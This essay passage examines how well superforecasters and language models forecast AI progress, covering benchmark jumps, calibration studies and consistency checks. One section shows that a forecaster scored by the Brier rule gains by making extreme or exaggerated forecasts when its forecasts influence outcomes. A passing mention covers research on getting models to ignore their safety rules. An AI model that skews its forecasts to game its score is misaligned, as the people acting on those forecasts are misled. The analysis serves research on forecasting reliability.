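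Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. By July the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting a statistical tie. This may not settle the question, since AI hadn't yet won, but the tie came much earlier than most of the panel seemed to expect. Several superforecasters had warned that an early win was likely for reasons unrelated to skill, such as one of many AI systems passing the mark by luck.

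In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They now expect the ForecastBench result two years sooner than the experts do, and they expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. The superforecasters may have corrected their forecasts after seeing their own record, which is what calibration feedback is meant to make forecasters do. They may equally have reacted to the same AI news as everyone else. Nobody has run an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

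### Why the forecasts missed

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. This works well for coups and elections, but in AI the past rate can come from a period of slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helps run the panel, explains how he forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. He noted that the problems had been around for roughly 100 years on average and that people had solved one. He moved furthest from that slow rate because of a remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster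 both gave about 20%.

Outdated base rates can't be the whole explanation, because they don't explain why the Metaculus crowd expected too much growth in computing and papers. Extending a recent trend doesn't reliably prevent errors. Epoch thinks some respondents misjudged Cybench because they ignored the trend in scores, but people did extend a trend when forecasting revenue, and their forecasts were still far too low.

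The way benchmarks are built makes their scores jump even when models improve steadily. Suppose a model's log odds of solving a typical problem rise by the same amount every year, and its score goes from 1% to 10% in one year. Its score will then reach 55% the next year and 93% the year after. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the two latest scores would predict 19% instead of 55%, then 100% instead of 93%. Straight-line forecasts are therefore too low at first and too high later, and forecasters need their widest ranges in the middle of the curve.

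Something similar happened in the 2025 survey, when OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. The median forecast made before o3's result was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The nearly perfect figure of 40% in the table therefore seems to mix people who hadn't seen the jump with people who slightly overreacted to it. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters argued that scores in the steep part of the curve would soon approach the ceiling, and their forecasts were too high.

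Whether a forecast looks good can also depend on small details of measurement. On FrontierMath, o3's score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final figure came from Epoch's, which tend to give lower scores. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) finds similar problems throughout the record of AI progress, with changing test procedures, new benchmark versions that don't keep the same scale, and repeated observations that depend heavily on a few sources.

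Because of how a question is worded, its official answer can be "no" even if the event people care about happens. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, accepts a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication. Mayland noticed that a solution therefore had to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027, and he put the chance for 2027 at 2%. A correct proof published in 2026 would still resolve that question as "no".

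Mayland suspects that the same rule lowered the panel's forecasts for 2030, so their median of 20% may understate how likely they thought a proof was. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter in another way. It requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that an AI found with a mathematician's guidance might not count. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

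Other questions depend on what particular people will say. One in the persuasion tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Some of the expert panel's questions are about what its own members will conclude, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after a reader showed that it misdescribed one of these questions.

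More questions would help only if they are independent enough. Suppose 20% of the true values land above a forecaster's 90th percentile, twice as many as should. That error would reach two standard errors after about 36 independent questions. The persuasion tournament has only four AI results, and the Metaculus tournament's 69 questions may also be too few once the overlapping ones are grouped together. The persuasion tournament's next large batch resolves in 2030, when the forecasts will be eight years old.

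## Whether language models are calibrated on questions about AI

Anyone who wants forecasts about AI from a language model has to rely mostly on its record with other subjects. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Rewarding a model for accurate probabilities makes it calibrated on questions like the ones it trained on.
2. Questions about AI are similar enough to those questions.
3. Enough AI questions resolve soon enough to train the model or check it.
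4. The forecast doesn't change the outcome.

US rain forecasters had the equivalent of all four. They practised on the same kind of event they were later judged on, they could check each forecast against a rain gauge within about a day and a half, and their forecasts didn't affect the rain. With AI, each step is open to doubt.

A non-exhaustive search found no evaluation that reports a language model's calibration on AI questions alone. The nearest evidence comes from questions about technology in general and from attempts to predict the results of AI research.

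### Results so far

Evaluations that split their results by topic tend to put AI in a wider category. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for example, sorts 568 questions into technology, geopolitics, economics, health, and science and the environment. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gives calibration errors by topic, and some models had a higher error on technology, but a technology question could be about phones instead of AI.

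*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* includes 95 science and technology questions from Polymarket that resolved at the end of June 2025 or later. Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025, had a Brier score of 0.159 on them without searching the web, compared with 0.183 across all topics. Lower scores are better, so it did no worse on science and technology than overall, although a difference that small on 95 questions could easily be chance. A Brier score doesn't show whether the model was calibrated.

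The spring 2026 bot tournament had questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Metaculus lists AI as one of the tournament's 17 subject categories but gives no results by category.

The tests on AI research are much larger. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers had worked better, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. With a tool for finding related papers, its accuracy rose from 52% before training to 77% after. On 45 of the pairs, it got 29 right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 22. On 33 pairs involving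 unpublished ideas, it got 21 right.

Wen and colleagues had the model name a winner without giving a probability, so their results say nothing about calibration.

Predicting a score is harder than picking a winner. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 read descriptions of benchmarks and predicted the scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On 1,523 results from 2025, it missed by an average of 14.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Always guessing the average score would have given an average error of 23.0 points. Seven PhD students made 20 predictions each and missed by an average of 19.6 points, on a set where always guessing the average would have given an error of 21.7.

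Park and colleagues also ran a live test on 79 results from newly released papers, before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5 with web search was off by 14.1 points on average, and by 9.3 on the 23 predictions it made with more than 50% confidence. Its confidence was therefore somewhat informative about its accuracy, but that doesn't make the confidence calibrated, as Park and colleagues point out about their main results.

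*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models predict the score of an AI experiment from its description. A simple baseline is to predict that the next experiment will score the same as the last one. Models have closed half the gap between that baseline's error and the lowest possible error, which is above zero because repeated experiments give different results. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. This is evidence of growing skill, but the predictions are single scores without probabilities, so they can't show whether the models are calibrated.

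### Training on the results of AI research

Outcome rewards did improve calibration on news questions, although the trained forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied was still overconfident.

The one study that measured calibration on AI research found mixed results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave small models two ideas and a benchmark, and asked which idea would score higher. They used 10,619 pairs for training and 869 for testing, all on language tasks such as answering questions and writing code. They calculated probabilities from how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, rather than asking the model to state them, and averaged over both orders of presenting the ideas.

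| Model | Training | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | None | 0.251 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | Correct answers | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | None | 0.264 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | Reward for being right | 0.176 to 0.219 | 0.158 to 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly | None | 0.269 | 0.155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly | Correct answers | 0.213 | 0.121 |

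The untrained models did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Training made all of them much better at telling good ideas from bad ones, but it made Qwen's calibration worse. Chance alone would produce an expected calibration error of only about 0.03 on a test this size, so noise is unlikely to explain the decline.

This isn't surprising for the versions that reasoned first, because their reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and Damani and colleagues had already found that such a reward leaves a model far too confident. The result for the directly trained version is more puzzling, because training on correct answers in this way is the same as training with a log score, which is proper. Repetition may be part of the reason. Each idea in the training set appeared in about seven pairs, so the model could have learned which particular ideas win, become overconfident,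 and stayed overconfident on new ideas. But Llama had the same training and became better calibrated, so repetition can't fully explain the result.

Training with a proper score therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions, even ones that closely resemble the training questions. Platt scaling might remove much of Qwen's error, since the trained model's forecasts already contain the information and mainly the probabilities have to be adjusted.

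### How AI questions differ

A model trained on one set of questions may do worse on another. Mule and colleagues also tested their models on 705 pairs of ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. They counted a pair as right only if the model chose the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5, which had no special training, fell from 61% to 46%, so the new pairs were probably harder in general. The directly trained Qwen model fell further, from 77% to 46%, and lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5.

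AI changes quickly, so a model's knowledge of it soon goes out of date. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, on the same pairs as GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more partly because its training data included more recent research, but GPT-3.5 was also a weaker model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

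The Polymarket results suggest that old training data doesn't always lead to poor forecasts. Two Qwen models whose training data ended around October 2023 answered the 95 science and technology questions, which resolved at least 20 months later. The smaller model scored 0.274, its worst result on any topic, but the larger one scored 0.179, about the same as the Claude models. Since the two Qwen models have the same cutoff date, model size probably matters more here than the cutoff.

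Instructions can also build in assumptions about the pace of change. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most questions, and 67% of the tournament's yes-or-no questions did resolve "no". On AI questions, the advice could lead bots to underestimate the chance of change. It is also ambiguous, because the status quo in AI could mean that a benchmark record stays where it is or keeps rising at the usual rate. Nobody appears to have tested the bots with and without this advice on AI questions.

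Even without such advice, a model can learn from its training questions that most things don't happen. Suppose it learns from questions that resolve "yes" with frequency $\pi$, and then answers AI questions that resolve "yes" with frequency $\pi'$. If it reads the evidence equally well on both, the correct probability $p'$ is related to the one it gives, $p$, by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

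In Turtel and colleagues' training set, 27% of questions resolved "yes". If 45% of some set of AI questions did, correcting the model's forecasts would mean multiplying their odds by 2.2, which would raise a forecast of 20% to 36% and one of 60% to 77%. This correction is Platt scaling with a multiplier of 1 and a positive $b$, so only $b$ would need to be estimated. But the estimate has to come from AI questions, and even the sign of $b$ is uncertain, because the Metaculus crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing.

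A correction based on past AI questions can also go out of date. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power and data would have suggested a slowdown. A forecaster who had learned the old trend and doubled its rate would still have expected less than a third of the actual improvement.

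Web search helps only once the information is public. OpenAI published its figures on November 22, so even a model with excellent search tools could have missed the change for most of the year. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because rain gauge readings aren't commercial secrets.

Recent results can greatly improve a language model's predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicted how much various changes to a training method would improve a small AI model. Its score measured how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Giving the language model records of 320 earlier experiments raised its score on 160 new ones from about 0.6 to 0.9. Without the records, increasing its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised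 the score only from 0.61 to 0.65.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that a forecasting model made to answer before it wrote any reasoning mostly gave the same answer and confidence as it did afterwards, which fits the small effect of extra reasoning. Telling a model to think carefully about how fast AI is moving may therefore improve its forecasts less than giving it last month's results.

However, records from other settings can mislead. One change Wang and colleagues tested was a variant of Muon, an optimizer that controls how a model's parameters change during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that copies the nearest past cases predicted an improvement. In the new setting, the starting method already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. The language model had predicted this almost exactly without any records.

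On average, records from other settings improved the language model's ranking of changes from 0.63 to 0.73, but they reduced its average error by only 7% and increased the error in one of the five settings. Knowledge of which changes are better seems to transfer between settings more easily than knowledge of how much better they are. If the same is true of probabilities, a model could keep much of its resolution on AI questions while losing its calibration.

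### How many AI questions it would take

Suppose a model gives AI events a 20% chance, and someone wants to know whether those forecasts are off by 10 points. The gap reaches two standard errors when

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n}} = 0.10$$

which gives $n$ = 64 independent questions, all with forecasts near 20%. Even then, a real 10-point error would cross the threshold only about half the time. Catching it four times out of five takes about 140 questions, and a 5-point error needs 256 just to reach two standard errors.

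The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, of which about 165 were yes-or-no. If a third of the yes-or-no questions had been about AI, and the forecasts had spread evenly over ten probability levels, there would have been five or six AI forecasts at each level. Metaculus runs about three tournaments a year, so collecting 64 forecasts at one level would take nearly four years.

AI outcomes also tend to move together, since one strong model can set records on several benchmarks, raise its maker's revenue and prompt new rules. If the outcomes in one tournament have a correlation of 0.2, six questions provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, and the wait becomes seven years. Metaculus gives some questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to be linked, which makes the rankings fairer but doesn't add evidence. Writing questions automatically from AI news would produce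 thousands a year, but many would depend on the same few releases.

A cruder test is feasible with roughly 64 independent questions in total. It pools all the levels and checks only whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. It would reveal a general bias against change, for example, but would miss errors in opposite directions because they cancel.

AI experiments could supply far more questions. The 2,653 that Wang and colleagues collected took an average of about 65 hours each on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a well-funded laboratory could run hundreds just to test a forecaster. The laboratory would have to ask the forecaster for probabilities, which Wang and colleagues did not do. Good calibration on such experiments would be useful to the laboratory, but it would be little evidence of good calibration on questions such as whether a government will restrict AI exports next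 year.

All of this applies to questions that resolve within months. A model that makes a forecast about 2036 will be out of use long before the answer is known. Testing its successor on the same question would risk leakage, since the successor's training data might include the answer.

Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and another gives 10%. If the decade passes safely, the first had given that outcome a 98% chance and the second 90%. This favours the first forecaster by odds of only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence for ten years of waiting, and the only other possible outcome is a catastrophe.

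### Checks that don't need the answer

When outcomes are too far away to check, researchers can at least test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. The chance that AI passes some test by 2030 can't be higher than the chance that it does so by 2035, and the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) turns such rules into a score by calculating how much money a trader could make from the contradictions. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the trader can sell the model two bets, one on each outcome, for 60 cents apiece. The trader collects $1.20, pays one dollar on whichever bet wins, and keeps 20 cents.

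One study found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlation may arise only because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Training a model to be consistent could improve its results on consistency checks without making its forecasts more accurate.

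The St. Louis weather forecasters' area forecasts were badly calibrated, and a consistency check would have caught only part of the problem. It would have flagged the times when they thought rain was less likely somewhere in an area than at one gauge inside it. But far more often they gave the same number for the area as for every gauge, which is logically consistent. Similarly, two models that forecast human-level AI in 2028 and in 2060 can both be perfectly consistent even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

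Another substitute is to test the model on related questions whose answers are known. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) does this for estimates of cybersecurity risk from AI. For two of its benchmarks, which had results for 20 and 23 AI agents, the researchers hid one agent's success rate and asked language models to estimate it from the others. Across the tests, the ECE was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. However, the models' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

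The good result on single estimates and the poor one on ranges can both be right, because a model's estimates can be close on average while its ranges are too narrow. The range matters more for rare disasters. Estimating one agent's score from the scores of 19 others is also much easier than estimating the damage from an unprecedented kind of attack.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can influence the people who decide the outcome. If a company's own model predicts a security incident after a product launch, the company may add safeguards and prevent it. Researchers call this performative prediction. Alur and colleagues note that widely available AI forecasters could make financial markets harder to predict. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need methods.

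Such feedback breaks the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty, because the proof assumes that the chance of the event stays the same whatever the forecaster says. Suppose a research manager gives a project more computing power when a model is optimistic about it, so that the chance of success is

$$q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

where $p$ is the model's forecast. The only calibrated forecast is 50%, because the project then succeeds half the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.25. If the model says 100%, the project succeeds 80% of the time and the expected score is 0.20. If it says 0%, the project succeeds 20% of the time and the score is again 0.20. So the model scores better by making an extreme forecast that is wrong a fifth of the time than by being calibrated.

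A forecast can also make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose an accident has a 40% chance when nobody expects it, and warnings based on a forecast of $p$ reduce that to $0.4(1-p)$. The calibrated forecast is about 29%, but the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by saying 33%, which lowers the chance of an accident to 27%. The distortion is smaller here, but exaggerating the risk still improves the forecaster's score.

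Training on old questions avoids this incentive because the outcomes were settled before the model made its forecasts. But it teaches the model how often things happen when nobody acts on those forecasts. If companies and governments start to act on them, the model's record on old questions will become a worse guide to its accuracy. Training on live questions would account for this change, but would also reward the model for pushing events towards whatever is easiest to predict. This concern is mostly theoretical for now, because few people had any reason to act on a bot's forecast in the tournaments and training runs so far.

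The lack of feedback on low forecasts will probably matter first in AI research, because the purpose of predicting experiments is to decide which ones to run. In one test, Wang and colleagues had the model pick the three most promising of 16 proposed experiments. The results of the other 13 were already known, but a laboratory using the method to save money would never run them. It would learn how often its high forecasts came true and almost nothing about its low ones. To check the low ones, it would have to use some of its computing power on experiments it expected to fail.
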